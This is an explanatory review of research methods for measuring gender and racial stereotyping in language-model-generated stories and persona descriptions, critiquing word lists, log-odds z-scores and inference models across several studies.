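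Both percentages are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't give the share of men in the test data. If it matched the share in all the GPT-2 stories with a known gender, a program that always guessed "male" would be right 64 percent of the time, and 68 percent would be a small improvement. If the test data had equal numbers of men and women, 68 percent would be a large improvement. The two results can't be compared, since one program was given a single sentence and the other was given inferences from a whole story. Neither test included the most important check of the method, which is whether human readers would infer the same traits.

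Huang and colleagues acknowledge that COMeT might introduce gender bias and leave the matter to future work. Mehrabi and colleagues had already found crude prejudice in a version trained on ConceptNet, which stated that "muslim" causes terrorism and "mexican" causes poverty. That version learned from different data, and Mehrabi and colleagues named the groups, whereas Huang and colleagues hid the protagonist's gender. Their COMeT could still have applied stereotypes to activities. If it tends to describe people who cook as kind and people who repair engines as clever, and women do more of the cooking in the stories, women will get lower intellect scores partly because of the traits COMeT associates with cooking.

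Cleaning the training data helps a little. When Mehrabi and colleagues removed positive and negative statements about groups and retrained COMeT, the share of its output that people judged neutral rose from 55.8 to 60.5 percent, but the share they judged valid fell from 55.8 to 49.9 percent.

### Reddit writers and GPT-3.5

Huang, Vishnubhotla and Rudzicz (2024), in *The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset*, used COMeT on a much larger collection. They took about 97,000 story ideas from a Reddit forum, such as the moon being an egg about to hatch, along with the 272,600 stories forum members wrote in response. They had GPT-3.5 write 206,226 stories of about 500 words from the same ideas, telling it to write as a Reddit user who wanted upvotes.

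They scored each protagonist on six dimensions. Three came from a lexicon that rates some 20,000 words for valence (how pleasant the word is), arousal (how active or excited) and dominance (how much in control). The others were power, appearance and intellect, whose word lists came from the research on amateur fiction. For the four dimensions with opposites, they drew an arrow from the low words to the high ones. Appearance and intellect have no opposites, so the researchers used average similarity to the words on each list.

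This choice matters because the researchers tested both ways of scoring on words with known ratings. The arrow's scores had rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.79 with the ratings, compared with 0.34 to 0.53 for average similarity. The researchers ran this test only on valence, arousal and dominance, because the lists for power, appearance and intellect have no graded ratings. The scores for appearance and intellect therefore use average similarity, the method that did worse, and were not tested themselves. The researchers also say they did not check the scores for whole stories or the traits that COMeT extracted.

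The table gives the average scores for protagonists with "he" or "she" pronouns, on a scale where 0 is the average of all the stories. The gap is the women's score minus the men's.

| Dimension | Reddit men | Reddit women | Gap | GPT-3.5 men | GPT-3.5 women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | −0.43 | −0.38 | +0.05 | 0.34 | 0.47 | +0.13 |
| Arousal | 0.30 | 0.22 | −0.08 | −0.24 | −0.37 | −0.13 |
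| Dominance | −0.47 | −0.53 | −0.06 | 0.45 | 0.37 | −0.08 |
| Power | −0.38 | −0.45 | −0.07 | 0.39 | 0.24 | −0.15 |
| Appearance | 0.22 | 0.36 | +0.14 | −0.33 | −0.13 | +0.20 |
| Intellect | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.04 | −0.09 | −0.16 | −0.07 |

Huang, Vishnubhotla and Rudzicz conclude that people and GPT-3.5 have similar biases. The gap between female and male characters runs in the same direction for both on all six dimensions, though GPT-3.5's is always wider. But GPT-3.5's women scored lower for appearance and higher for power than the Reddit writers' men. GPT-3.5 wrote cheerful, capable characters of both genders, and its women still scored slightly lower for power than its men.

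All of these gaps are small. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen GPT-3.5 story about a woman would score higher on appearance than a randomly chosen one about a man about 57 percent of the time. For the Reddit stories, the figure is 54 percent. Every difference was statistically significant, as one would expect with so many stories.

GPT-3.5's wider gaps might also come from the prompts. When a prompt mentioned a man or a woman, GPT-3.5 usually kept that gender for its protagonist, while the Reddit writers changed it more often. If prompts about women tend to involve different subjects from prompts about men, GPT-3.5's stories would reflect that difference more strongly than the Reddit stories, even if the model treated both genders alike. Comparing male and female protagonists within the same prompt would separate the two explanations.

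The study also scored the adjectives and verbs that a parser attached to each protagonist, much as Lucy and Bamman had done. The differences between men and women mostly ran the same way with or without the inference step, but the step changed how other groups of stories compared, especially on appearance and intellect.

Some of COMeT's inferences were poor. In one Reddit story, an airline passenger discovers that the window is a screen. COMeT's traits for the passenger include "curious" and "inquisitive", which are reasonable, but also "home", "break", "window" and "mad". In the passage, "mad" describes only the flight attendant.

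### Newer models as readers

COMeT is now obsolete, but better inference models can still be used with word lists. In *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi*, Kumar, Gautam and colleagues (2026) scored 23,400 short texts written in the voices of Indian professionals. They turned whole sentences into embeddings, which can capture more than single words, but compared them with sentences built from about 200 stereotypical words for each gender. Human annotators usually found texts written with a personality description more stereotyped than texts without one, but the reported percentages don't show whether the annotators chose the texts with the more extreme scores.

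In *Show, Don't Tell*, Jaipersaud, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested whether the lists were needed. They had GPT and Claude models write 2,000 stories in which each character had an assigned level of intellect, appearance and power, shown through actions rather than words such as "clever" or "beautiful". Google's Gemini then tried to infer the levels. It did best when it read the whole story and answered directly, worse when it first reduced each character to a few adjectives, and worse still when it did that one sentence at a time, though all three methods did better than COMeT. The "correct" levels were those in the instructions to the writing models, and people checked only 100 of the stories, so the test shows that one model can recover what another was told to convey.

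A language model that reads the story itself can pick up behaviour that no word list anticipates. Rosenbusch (2026), in *LLM_annotate*, describes Dave, who serves himself before passing the bowl to his grandmother while his father shakes his head. The father comes across as strict about manners, though no single word describes him that way. Rosenbusch's software prompts a language model to list what characters do and what traits this suggests. On the script of *The Simpsons Movie*, a human reviewer accepted 95 of 100 sampled entries. That figure doesn't account for behaviour the model missed, and the number of omissions can be large. On *Pride and Prejudice*, the software produced 1,981 entries when the model was given about two pages at a time, but only 578 when it was given whole chapters.

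How well models agree with human readers varies with the task. In *From Individuals to Interactions* (2025), two models matched the majority view of four annotators in 82 and 86 percent of cases on characters' status, but in only about 69 percent on the main character. Agreement was much weaker in *Once Upon a Bias*, where a model compared pairs of children's stories. Weighted kappas there ranged from 0.18 to 0.36, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

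Gender also affects newer models' output when the text states it. When Jaipersaud and colleagues added personal details to their anonymous stories, Gemini's accuracy on power fell by about 6 percent for characters described as women but did not fall for those described as men. *Angry Men, Sad Women* (2024) and *From Anger to Joy* (2025) both found that models tend to attribute anger to men and sadness to women.

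In *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) rewrote 11,270 real Reddit disputes with the genders changed. Depending on the model, 5 to 19 percent of the verdicts on who was to blame changed, usually in a woman's favour. In one dispute, a man refuses to move near his partner's university because of the cost. Three of the four models excused him when the partner was a man and blamed him when the partner was a woman.

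Hiding gender prevents this reaction, but what the inference model learned in training still affects its inferences. In *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (2025), a model trained on captions about women and another trained on captions about men inferred markedly different emotions from the same 1,000 captions with gender removed. Researchers who leave gender in can measure part of the problem by running the inference model on each story twice, with the genders swapped the second time. If nothing else changes, any difference in the inferred traits comes from the inference model.

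## A list of racial stereotypes tested against generated portrayals

Most of the studies described so far compared women with men. "Marked Personas", by Cheng and colleagues, compared groups defined by both race and gender, such as Asian women and Latina women. The researchers began with a list of racial stereotypes that psychologists had collected from students. The list gave a result for one model that made little sense, and they turned to a method that needs no list. Most of their evidence comes from short descriptions of imaginary people, but they also applied the method to 450 stories.

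### Where the list came from

The list comes from *An Intersectional Analysis of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2013), by the psychologists Negin Ghavami and Letitia Anne Peplau, who asked American undergraduates to name attributes of various groups. Some students considered a race or gender alone, such as Black people or women, and others considered a combination, such as Black women. *Sexism and Stereotypes*, part of a W. W. Norton psychology textbook, reprints some of the answers. Those for Black people in general include "ghetto/unrefined", "criminals", "athletic", "loud" and "gangsters".

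There is good reason to think such a list is valid, because it records associations that people know rather than ones a researcher made up. But when students were given a race without a gender, they mostly described its men. Of the fifteen most common attributes for Black people, twelve were also among the top fifteen for Black men, but only five were among the top fifteen for Black women. A list for Black people in general is therefore likely to cover Black women poorly. Some attributes also apply to more than one group, as when the students described both Black men and White men as tall.

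### Counting the listed words

Cheng and colleagues compared portrayals by two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and a version of GPT-3.5, with descriptions that Kambhatla, Stewart and Mihalcea had collected in 2022 from Black and White Americans. These people described themselves, and also wrote as an imagined person of a given race, with instructions to convince readers of that person's race and gender without stating either. Cheng and colleagues gave the models the same instruction for imagined people, along with five shorter ones, such as a request to imagine a Black woman and describe her.

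The researchers then calculated what percentage of the words in each description appeared on the students' lists for Black and White people. By this measure the models stereotyped more than the human writers did. As expected, GPT-4 used words from each list more often when portraying the group that list described.

Eleven words from the Black list never appeared in the generated portrayals: *ghetto*, *unrefined*, *criminal*, *gangster*, *poor*, *unintelligent*, *uneducated*, *dangerous*, *vernacular*, *violent* and *lazy*. Nearly all of them are insults. The models kept to words that sound neutral or flattering, such as *tall* and *athletic*, but used them so often that their totals were higher than those of the human writers, who used a wider range of the list.

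Strangely, GPT-3.5's White portrayals contained more words from the list of Black stereotypes than its Black portrayals did. One White portrayal begins by describing a white man as "generally tall and athletic". Taken at face value, the scores mean that GPT-3.5 applied Black stereotypes mainly to White people.

The list no longer captured much, because the insults were absent and the score depended on a few compliments that GPT-3.5 also used for White people. Its portrayals of Black people had their own distinctive words, including *strength*, *resilient*, *justice*, *proud* and *determined*. GPT-4's portrayals were similar. In one, a Black woman looks in the mirror, sees "unspoken strength and resilience" in her eyes, and calls her hair a crown passed down from generations of strong Black women. A writer can express the whole stereotype of the strong Black woman without using the words the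 students supplied.

The list could not detect stereotypes that were in the text, which is a failure of coverage. In the White portrayals, it also had a validity problem, because "tall" in a description of a White man isn't evidence of a stereotype about Black people. The two errors pushed the scores in opposite directions and reversed their order.

GPT-4's scores are also suspect, because the same eleven words were missing from its portrayals. The scores came out in the expected order, so the problem was easy to miss. Cheng and colleagues also used the students' lists to compare two versions of GPT-3.5, and the newer version generally scored lower. The lower scores may not mean less stereotyping, since a model that has learned to avoid insults will score lower on a list full of insults even if it still stereotypes people in kinder words.

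### Comparing groups instead

Linguists call a word form "marked" when it has something added to it, like the *-s* in a plural noun. Social scientists also use the term for groups whose identity people usually mention, and call the groups people treat as the default "unmarked". For example, American writers often mention the race of someone who isn't White but leave Whiteness unstated. Cheng and colleagues take White people and men as the unmarked groups, citing research that found both to be the default in web text.

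Their method compares portrayals of a marked group with portrayals of an unmarked one and keeps the words that are unusually common in the first. The statistics come from *Fightin’ Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008), which developed them to find the words that separate Democrats from Republicans in US Senate speeches.

Simpler measures had worked badly for the researchers. When they subtracted one party's rate of use from the other's in speeches about abortion, *to* dominated the Democratic list and *the* dominated the Republican one, because the rates of very common words fluctuate by large amounts even when neither party favours them. When they divided instead, rare words ranked highest. The odds of a Republican using a form of "baby" were 5.4 times those of a Democrat, which is informative, but the ratio for "April", which is not, was even higher at 7.4.

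Their solution was to take the ratio and then ask how certain it is. The odds of a word are the number of times a group's texts contain it, divided by the number of all the other words in them. For groups *i* and *j*, the method takes the logarithm of one group's odds and subtracts the logarithm of the other's:

δ = log[(yᵢ + a) / (nᵢ + A − yᵢ − a)] − log[(yⱼ + a) / (nⱼ + A − yⱼ − a)]

Here yᵢ is the number of times the word appears in the texts about group *i*, and nᵢ is the total number of words in those texts. The prior works like a batch of ordinary text added to both groups, where the batch is *A* words long and contains the word *a* times. Cheng and colleagues base the prior on the other texts in their collection. It makes the groups look more alike, so a word used only a few times can't produce an enormous ratio.

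The method then divides δ by an estimate of its uncertainty:

z = δ / √(1/(yᵢ + a) + 1/(yⱼ + a))

Small counts make the square root large, which makes z small. Suppose there are 10,000 words about Black women, 10,000 about White people and 10,000 in the prior. All the counts below are invented.

| Word | Black women | White people | Prior | δ | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| resilience | 40 | 5 | 10 | 1.21 | 4.10 |
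| lantern | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1.39 | 1.24 |
| the | 520 | 500 | 500 | 0.02 | 0.47 |

*Lantern* has a higher δ than *resilience*, but its z is low because three uses are weak evidence. *The* has a larger raw difference than *lantern* but an even lower z. Cheng and colleagues keep words with a z above 1.96, a conventional statistical cut-off, so here they would keep only *resilience*.

If a model used a word equally often for both groups, z would still exceed 1.96 by chance about 2.5 percent of the time. Because the method tests the entire vocabulary, these errors add up. Among 2,000 words with no real difference, one could expect up to 50 false hits, though the prior reduces the number. Monroe and colleagues warn that the method offers no clear line between words that matter and words that don't. For readers who need one, they suggest a different prior that sets most of the differences to exactly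 zero.

For a combined group such as Black women, a word must be unusually common in their portrayals when compared separately with all the White portrayals and with all the portrayals of men. If *resilience* had a z-score of 4.10 against the White portrayals but only 1.5 against the portrayals of men, the researchers would drop it.

This rule can admit words that are not particular to Black women. Suppose a model used a word equally often for all Black people and never for anyone else. Only one in five of the men in the study is Black, so the word would be five times as common for Black women as for men in general, and with enough text it would pass both tests. GPT-4's list for Black women includes "african", which is also on its list for Black people in general, and "her", which applies to women in general. Isolating what is particular to Black women would also require comparing their portrayals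 with those of Black men and of White women.

Because men are a default in the analysis, the published results have no separate list for Black men. The students named "quick to anger" as an attribute of Black men but not of Black women. A stereotype like that could show up only in the list for Black people of all genders, where other portrayals would dilute it.

### What set the portrayals apart

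The study covered five racial groups (Asian, Black, Latino, Middle Eastern and White) and three genders (men, women and nonbinary people), which makes 15 combinations. Each model wrote 15 portrayals of each combination for each of the six prompts. With two models, that comes to 2,700 portrayals.

The generated portrayals were almost entirely pleasant. A program that measures how positive a text sounds, on a scale from −1 to 1, gave GPT-4's portrayals an average score of 0.83 and GPT-3.5's 0.93. None of the distinguishing words that Cheng and colleagues highlight was negative. The table lists some of GPT-4's words for women beside attributes the students had named for the same groups.

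| Group | Attributes from students | Words that passed the test for GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | have an attitude, loud, overweight, confident | strength, resilience, beautiful, braids, crown |
| Asian women | quiet, short, shy, intelligent | petite, delicate, silky, almond-shaped |
| Middle Eastern women | covered, religious, quiet, oppressed | hijab, headscarf, modest, flowing |
| Latina women | feisty, curvy, loud, good cooks | vibrant, curves, curvaceous, rhythm |

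For Middle Eastern and Latina women, some of the same ideas appear in both columns but in different words, so a search for "covered" would not find "hijab". For Black women, the two columns have little in common. The most unflattering attributes the students listed do not appear in the generated portrayals. Words for strength appear instead, and a list built from the students' answers would have missed them.

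The evidence is strongest for *resilience*. Besides running the test, Cheng and colleagues counted how many portrayals of each group contained "resilient" or "resilience", and found the words mainly in portrayals of Black women and other women of colour. That count includes the comparisons with Black men and White women that the two-test rule leaves out. According to W. W. Norton's textbook, the image of the strong Black woman can make it harder for Black women to look after themselves and seek help.

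The evidence for tropicalism, the portrayal of Latin Americans through bright colours and rhythmic music, is uneven. GPT-4's words for Latina women fit it well. For GPT-3.5, the only word that passed the test, apart from pronouns and words for the group itself, was "vibrant". Cheng and colleagues also cite "passionate", "spicy" and "dance", but those came from a second method, a classifier trained to tell the groups apart by the words used to describe them. It ranks words by how useful they are for that task and doesn't test whether the differences could be due to chance.

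The classifier is hard to assess. The researchers removed pronouns and explicit mentions of race and gender before training it. They report an average accuracy of 96 percent for GPT-4 and 92 percent for GPT-3.5, and conclude that the groups are easy to tell apart. But they used a "one-vs-all" design, in which each portrayal is classified as belonging to one particular group or not. If the accuracy refers to those yes-or-no answers, always answering no would be right 93 percent of the time for each of the 15 combinations, and 80 percent of the time for each of the five races.

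The word "petite" distinguished Asian women in every model the researchers analysed. They connect it with Western images of Asian women as exotic and submissive, and argue that it has meaning only against a White norm. But the students listed "small build/petite" as an attribute of *White* women, so the word alone can't show which association a model is drawing on.

The sentence around a word can often show whether the word is part of a stereotype. In one of GPT-4's portrayals, an Asian woman says that her petite frame lets her move through life "without drawing unnecessary attention". This makes her size a reason for her to be unobtrusive, which plainly links it to submissiveness. A White man in another portrayal also describes his body, but he mentions his pale skin only because it turns red when he is careless with sunscreen, and the description doesn't turn it into a character trait.

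Some of the words seem to contradict stereotypes. In GPT-3.5's portrayals, *leader* and *powerful* are distinctive only of Black people. Cheng and colleagues suspect that this comes from OpenAI's attempts to reduce bias, but they could not check because OpenAI had not published its methods. They object to this pattern for the same reason they object to calling only women independent. Readers may disagree about whether that makes *leader* a stereotype, and they cannot settle the question with a z-score.

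### Names, martial arts and hard work

The researchers requested stories with two prompts, one for a story about a person of a given race and gender and the other for a story with such a person as the main character. They collected 30 stories for each of the 15 combinations of race and gender and ran the same comparison.

About half of the words that passed the test for the five racial groups were names. The list for Asian characters includes *Ling*, *Mei*, *Kai* and *Takashi*, and the list for Middle Eastern characters includes *Ali*, *Hassan* and *Fatima*. Names score highly because a story repeats them and the formula counts each repetition as separate evidence. In the invented example above, the name *Sheila* would get a z of 2.47, enough to pass, if it appeared 12 times in a single story, never in the comparison texts and once in the prior. *Sheila* did pass for Black women in the actual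 study, which may mean only that one or two stories had a heroine of that name.

Lucy and Bamman removed characters' names before training their topic model. Cheng and colleagues left names in, which has some merit, because a model that names one Latina heroine after another Maria is producing little variety. But showing this requires counting the stories that have a Maria, because the z-score can't distinguish ten characters named Maria from one whose name the narrator repeats constantly.

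Once the names, pronouns and words for the groups themselves are set aside, only the list for nonbinary characters is still long:

| Group | Other words that passed the test |
|---|---|
| Asian characters | *martial*, *arts*, *China*, *Beijing*, *Shanghai* |
| Middle Eastern characters | *village*, *desert*, *culture* |
| Latino characters | *worked*, *hard*, *determined*, *business*, *Mexico*, *United*, *States* |
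| Women | *career*, *independent*, *dreams* |
| Men | *martial* |
| Nonbinary characters | many, including *acceptance*, *judgement*, *labels*, *belonging*, *safe* |
| Black characters | none |
| Black women | none |

*Martial* and *arts* are useful finds because few people would have put them on a list of stereotype words for power or appearance, and together they point to a familiar trope. Many of the words for nonbinary characters are about whether other people accept them. Cheng and colleagues claim more about the words for hard work and ambition than their results support. They write that words such as "determined", "dreams" and "worked hard" define stories about marked groups, "especially women of color". In their table, *determined*, *worked* and *hard* are significant for Latino characters of all genders, and *dreams* is significant for women of all races. None of these words is significant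 for Black, Asian, Middle Eastern or Latina women as separate groups. *Determined* appears in the entries for Latina and Middle Eastern women only as one of the classifier's words, which the table marks as not significant.

The same confusion affects the default groups. Cheng and colleagues say the significant words for these groups were neutral and give "town" as an example, but their table lists "town" as not significant.

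These results do not show that the stories about women of colour were free of stereotypes. With 30 stories per group and two tests for each word to pass, the method could easily miss a real difference. If a model writes about determination in many different words, each word may be too rare to pass.

### Li Hua, Jack and Delilah Washington

Cheng and colleagues print three of the stories. In one, Li Hua, an Asian woman, moves from China to the United States as a girl, studies computer science and joins a technology firm in New York. She has to "constantly prove herself" and notices how few Asian women work in her industry, but she draws motivation from her heritage and becomes one of the firm's top engineers.

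Delilah Washington, a Black woman, is an executive assistant at a media company. Her colleagues make negative remarks, and she faces stereotypes even though she is one of the hardest-working people there. She uses her success to prove them wrong and wins a promotion that usually goes to white men.

Jack is a White man who wants to see the world. He saves money, says goodbye to his family and friends, and leaves. He meets people with other beliefs and languages, takes some risks, discovers a strength he didn't know he had, and comes home with a new appreciation of his life.

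The opening sentence describes Jack as White, but his race doesn't affect the rest of his story. He travels, faces obstacles he chose himself, and comes to understand himself better. The women, Li Hua and Delilah, have to overcome other people's prejudice to earn recognition at work. Comparing single words could not have shown this difference because it lies in the plots.

Reading also shows that the same words can serve different purposes in different stories. Jack "had worked hard all his life", so his story contains two of the words that passed the test for Latino characters. His hard work explains how he could afford the trip, while Li Hua's is how she responds to being one of the few Asian women in her field. Delilah has "fierce determination", which a program looking for *determined* would not count unless it grouped related forms of a word, as Monroe and colleagues did with the Senate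 speeches.

Delilah's story also shows why critics distrust praise for resilience. Her company passes people over because of race and sex, and the story's solution is for Delilah to do her best, without anyone at the company having to change. Li Hua's story resembles another flattering stereotype, the "model minority", which presents Asian Americans as hard-working, clever and overachieving. W. W. Norton's textbook cites research in which teachers who treated Asian American students differently created conflict between those students and their classmates and added to the pressure on them. Jack's story also uses a trope, since the foreigners he meets have no names and serve mainly to broaden his mind.

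The three stories don't show how common such plots are, because Cheng and colleagues chose them out of 450 to illustrate a point and don't report how many of the others were similar. The three also include no White woman or Black man, so a reader can't tell whether Jack has an easier time because he is White or because he is a man. If stories about White women also revolved around sexism at the office, the contrast would be partly due to gender.

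Nor is it obvious that the women's plots are stereotypes. The textbook mentions a survey in which more than half of Asian American women scientists felt they had to keep proving their competence. Li Hua's experience is therefore realistic, and a model that never wrote about discrimination would attract criticism for ignoring it. The objection holds if the model rarely lets an Asian or Black woman do anything else, such as travel the world on her savings. To find out, someone would have to go through all 30 stories for each group and record how many turn on prejudice. (Literary scholars have since read a small set of generated stories more systematically.)

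### Identity in the prompt

Every prompt in the study named a race and a gender. Asking for a story about a Black woman may lead a model to make being a Black woman the subject of the story. The wording can't explain everything, because the prompt for Jack's story was just as explicit and his race disappears after one sentence. But it may exaggerate the differences, and most ordinary requests don't specify who the characters are.

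The longest prompt, taken from the study of human writers, goes further by asking for a description convincing enough to reveal an identity without stating it. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that this arguably encourages stereotypes. They pooled the six prompts because they found no significant differences in the top words between them. ChatGPT, which they tested separately, never refused the two prompts that told it to keep the identity implicit, but it refused the other four between 67 and 100 percent of the time, often stating that describing people by race promotes stereotyping.

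Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, tested how much a prompt's wording affects stereotyping. They had five openly available models write self-descriptions and social media profiles for 15 groups. Some prompts named the group, as in "a Hispanic woman", while others used only a title and surname, such as "Ms. Garcia". They also varied the format, for example by presenting the person's details as answers in an interview. Names and the interview format both led to less stereotyped descriptions.

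The surname seems to have conveyed the identity to the models, because the same two kinds of prompt also brought their answers to survey questions closer to those of real Americans in each group. So some of what Cheng and colleagues measured probably came from naming the identity outright, although we can't tell how much from their stories.

### Counting the words or interpreting them

Cheng and colleagues interpreted each distinguishing word using research on stereotypes. They didn't check whether other readers saw the same stereotypes in the portrayals, so someone who disagrees with their interpretation of "petite" or "vibrant" can only offer a competing one.

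Lutz and colleagues counted how many words distinguished each group from the default, which avoided having to interpret the words. Nonbinary, Middle Eastern and Hispanic people tended to have the most. As Lutz and colleagues point out, not every such word is tied to a stereotype. A group with twenty harmless words would score worse than one with five degrading ones. The count measures how differently a model describes a group. The researchers consider that difference a problem in itself, since they see little evidence that race and gender alone would make real people's self-descriptions distinguishable.

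Lutz and colleagues added measures that don't depend on particular words. One was how much the descriptions within a group varied. Nonbinary people again did badly, with less varied descriptions, while men's descriptions were among the most varied. Another was the language of the reply. All the prompts were in English, but up to 10.5 percent of the texts for Hispanic people came back in another language, compared with at most 0.8 percent for any other racial group. The researchers connect this with the stereotype of the perpetual foreigner.

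*LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (2025) compared generated texts using plain odds ratios, the measure that ranked "April" above "baby" in the Senate speeches. The models often used words about struggle, such as "challenges" and "justice", for nonbinary people, bisexuals and lesbians. This resembles the vocabulary of resilience in portrayals of Black women. The study also found that "love" was the word GPT and Gemini used most often for gay men, lesbians and bisexuals alike. Comparing those three groups only with each other would have hidden this, because any method based on differences misses what the groups share, and its results depend on which group the researcher picks as the default.

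*BIASEDTALES-ML* (2026), a study of generated stories in several languages, applied log-odds z-scores to gender and social class. In stories by the model Qwen-3-8B, "forest" and "river" were typical of stories about male characters, while "kitchen" and "garden", which the study describes as domestic or relational, were typical of stories about female characters. "Garden" was also typical of stories about wealthy families compared with working-class ones, and there the study groups it with words for leisure and beauty. The same statistic picked out "garden" in both comparisons, but a person had to decide whether the word suggested housework or pleasure.

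## Trait dictionaries checked against human readers

Few of the studies described so far compared their scores with readers' judgements of the same stories. Muthukumarana and colleagues did so in *Once Upon a Bias*. They asked language models for bedtime stories for daughters and for sons, then used published word lists to count words about character traits, work and family. The counts differed clearly between the two groups. But when three people read a sample, their judgements tracked the counts well for communion and poorly for agency, ability and family.

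### The stories

Lum and colleagues had already included bedtime stories in their tests, because many parents tell one every day and because a story can shape what a child thinks is possible. Muthukumarana and colleagues collected far more of them, using 16 models that ranged from a small version of Meta's Llama to GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their prompt varied the storyteller (12 options, including a mother, an uncle, a teacher and a family doctor), the child's gender (two options) and the country the family came from (35 options). They asked each model for five stories for every combination, or 67,200 stories in total.

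The prompt asked for a story of 100 to 200 words. The researchers discarded 4,327 refusals, fragments and failed attempts. They then kept a combination of model, country and storyteller only if it had at least one story for a daughter and one for a son. That left 62,711 stories in 6,367 matched contexts. Within a context, the prompts differ only in the child's gender.

### Where the word lists came from

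Psychologists often describe social judgement with two dimensions. Agency means pursuing goals and asserting oneself, and communion means being warm and attached to others. Common stereotypes associate agency with men and communion with women. Pietraszkiewicz, Formanowicz and colleagues (2019), in *The big two dictionaries*, compiled a word list for each dimension and found that the lists corresponded with people's ratings. They also found more agentic than communal words in advertisements for male-dominated jobs, and the reverse in those for female-dominated jobs.

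In *Comprehensive stereotype content dictionaries using a semi-automated method*, Nicolas and Bai (2021) divided warmth, which is close to communion, into sociability and morality. They divided competence, which is close to agency, into ability and assertiveness. Each of the four has one list of words for its high end and another for its low end, with *friendly* and *unfriendly* as examples for sociability.

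The researchers also measured the coverage of their lists. They began with 341 words from earlier research and asked 201 Americans to name characteristics of groups such as the elderly and the wealthy. The 341 words matched only 20 percent of the answers. The researchers then added related words from WordNet, a database that links English words to their synonyms and opposites, until they had 14,449. In a new survey, the longer lists matched 84 percent of the answers.

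That figure doesn't apply to the bedtime stories. It covers all 28 of Nicolas and Bai's dictionaries, including those for health, clothing and body parts, while Muthukumarana and colleagues drew their trait categories from only four. Survey respondents were also asked for single words, so their answers could not include a stereotype that takes a plot to express. Adding words automatically also brought in some odd ones, such as *setup* in the list for low morality, because a setup can be a false accusation.

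The lists for career and family have a different origin. In 2017 Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, showed that a model trained on web text had absorbed many of the associations that psychologists find in people. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) reprints two of the lists from that line of work:

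- Career: *executive, management, professional, corporation, salary, office, business, career*
- Family: *home, parents, children, family, cousins, marriage, wedding, relatives*

Eight words are enough for a word-embedding test, because it measures how close the words' embeddings lie to those of male and female names, regardless of how often people use the words. Counting the same words in stories measures only how often they appear.

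### Matching and negation

The communion dictionary contains word stems such as *commun-*, which also matches "communicate". Nicolas and Bai kept only the suitable matches when they compared the dictionaries, whereas Muthukumarana and colleagues did not filter the matches.

The software identified negated words using the parser's links and a three-word window. Such a rule could miss the negation in "Nobody in the village thought that Mara was brave" and wrongly discard "brave" from "not only brave but kind". A word that belongs to several dictionaries counts in each, so rises in agency and assertiveness may partly come from counting the same words twice.

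*Towards gender-inclusive job postings* compared programs that look for agentic and communal words in job advertisements and found that different ways of matching and counting the words can produce significantly different results.

### Comparing the rates

For each category, the researchers took the logarithm of the ratio between the two rates:

G = log(rate for sons / rate for daughters)

Stories for sons had more agency words than stories for daughters (34.88 per 1,000 words, compared with 32.14) but fewer communion words (46.00, compared with 49.33).

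- Agency: log(34.88 / 32.14) = 0.082
- Communion: log(46.00 / 49.33) = −0.070

The researchers then subtracted one result from the other to get a single score, which they call recipient stereotype alignment:

alignment = 0.082 − (−0.070) = 0.152

Undoing the logarithm gives 1.16. For every 100 communion words, stories for daughters had 65 agency words and stories for sons had 76, about 16 percent more. The published score is 0.151 because the researchers used a statistical model that compares daughters with sons only within the same matched context. This adjustment hardly changes the result here.

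The combined score is convenient, but very different changes can produce the same number. It can even be positive when both kinds of word become rarer. In stories for sons, words for high sociability were 14 percent less frequent and words for low sociability about 17 percent less frequent. The sociability score was therefore +0.031, which a reader might mistake for a sign that the stories for sons were friendlier.

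### How the stories differed

| Category | Rate for daughters | Rate for sons | Change after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 32.14 | 34.88 | +8.5% |
| Communion | 49.33 | 46.00 | −6.7% |
| High sociability | 37.77 | 32.31 | −14.4% |
| High morality | 30.67 | 31.20 | +1.7% |
| High ability | 21.08 | 23.82 | +13.0% |
| High assertiveness | 16.45 | 19.56 | +18.9% |
| Family | 4.99 | 4.81 | −3.7% |
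| Career | 0.017 | 0.037 | +112.4% |

All of these differences are statistically significant, and most fit familiar stereotypes, but they are small in any one story. The stories averaged about 186 words, so a typical one contained 6.0 agency words if written for a daughter and 6.5 if written for a son. More than 98 percent of the stories in each group contained both agency and communion words. A parent who read one story of each kind would be very unlikely to notice the difference, but over hundreds of stories, daughters and sons would hear slightly different vocabularies.

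Among the common categories, assertiveness increased most, but the increase is hard to interpret. When Nicolas and Bai showed people samples from the assertiveness dictionary and asked what the words were about, ratings on a six-point scale averaged 3.40 for confidence and 3.27 for emotion, so some of the increase may come from emotional language.

The morality results are also hard to interpret. Words for high morality rose by 1.7 percent in stories for sons, but words for low morality rose by 19 percent. Because the researchers counted words anywhere in a story, the larger rise could equally mean that the models wrote boys as naughtier or that they had the hero meet more thieves and liars.

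### Models, countries and storytellers

One of the 16 models, Llama 3.2 1B, produced too few usable stories for a fair comparison. The other 15 all had positive alignment scores, and 14 of those scores are unlikely to be due to chance. Mistral 7B had the lowest score, 0.025, with a margin of error that includes zero. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest, 0.402, which means the ratio of agency to communion words was about 49 percent higher in its stories for sons.

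Two models had moderate combined scores for different reasons. GPT-4.1 used almost the same amount of agency language for sons and daughters but less communion language for sons. Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, used more agency language for sons and the same amount of communion language for both. A parent who objects to timid heroines would have more reason to complain about Gemma, and one who objects to unaffectionate heroes would have more reason to complain about GPT-4.1, but the combined score doesn't show this difference.

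The researchers also checked whether the result depended on which of the five stories they used. For GPT-4.1, the agency difference was so small that it changed direction from one set of stories to another. The alignment score stayed positive in all five sets but varied from 0.02 to 0.11.

The choice of model affected the rate of agency words far more than the child's gender did. In stories for daughters, Gemma 3 12B used 45.55 agency words per 1,000 and GPT-OSS 20B, an open OpenAI model, used 16.88. That gap is more than ten times the average gap between stories for sons and stories for daughters.

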